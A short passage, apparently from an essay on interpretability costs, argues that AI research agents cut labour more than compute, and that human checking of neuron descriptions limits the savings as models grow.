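AI research agents lower the price of labour more than that of compute. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write code, run experiments and express their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They also checked the work by hand. Agents are most useful in tasks like this, where results are easy to check. Neuron descriptions have no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to test each one through interventions and decide whether it passed.

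Checking therefore limits the savings. If checking takes 10% of people's time and agents do the rest of the work for free, labour costs fall by at most a factor of ten. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so growth within a single model family could cancel that saving. The total cost of labelling every neuron would stay constant across that family only if the cost of each checked label fell about sixfold with every tenfold increase in parameters. Agents could achieve this if they also learned to do most of the checking, but people would then need a way to know when the agents were wrong.
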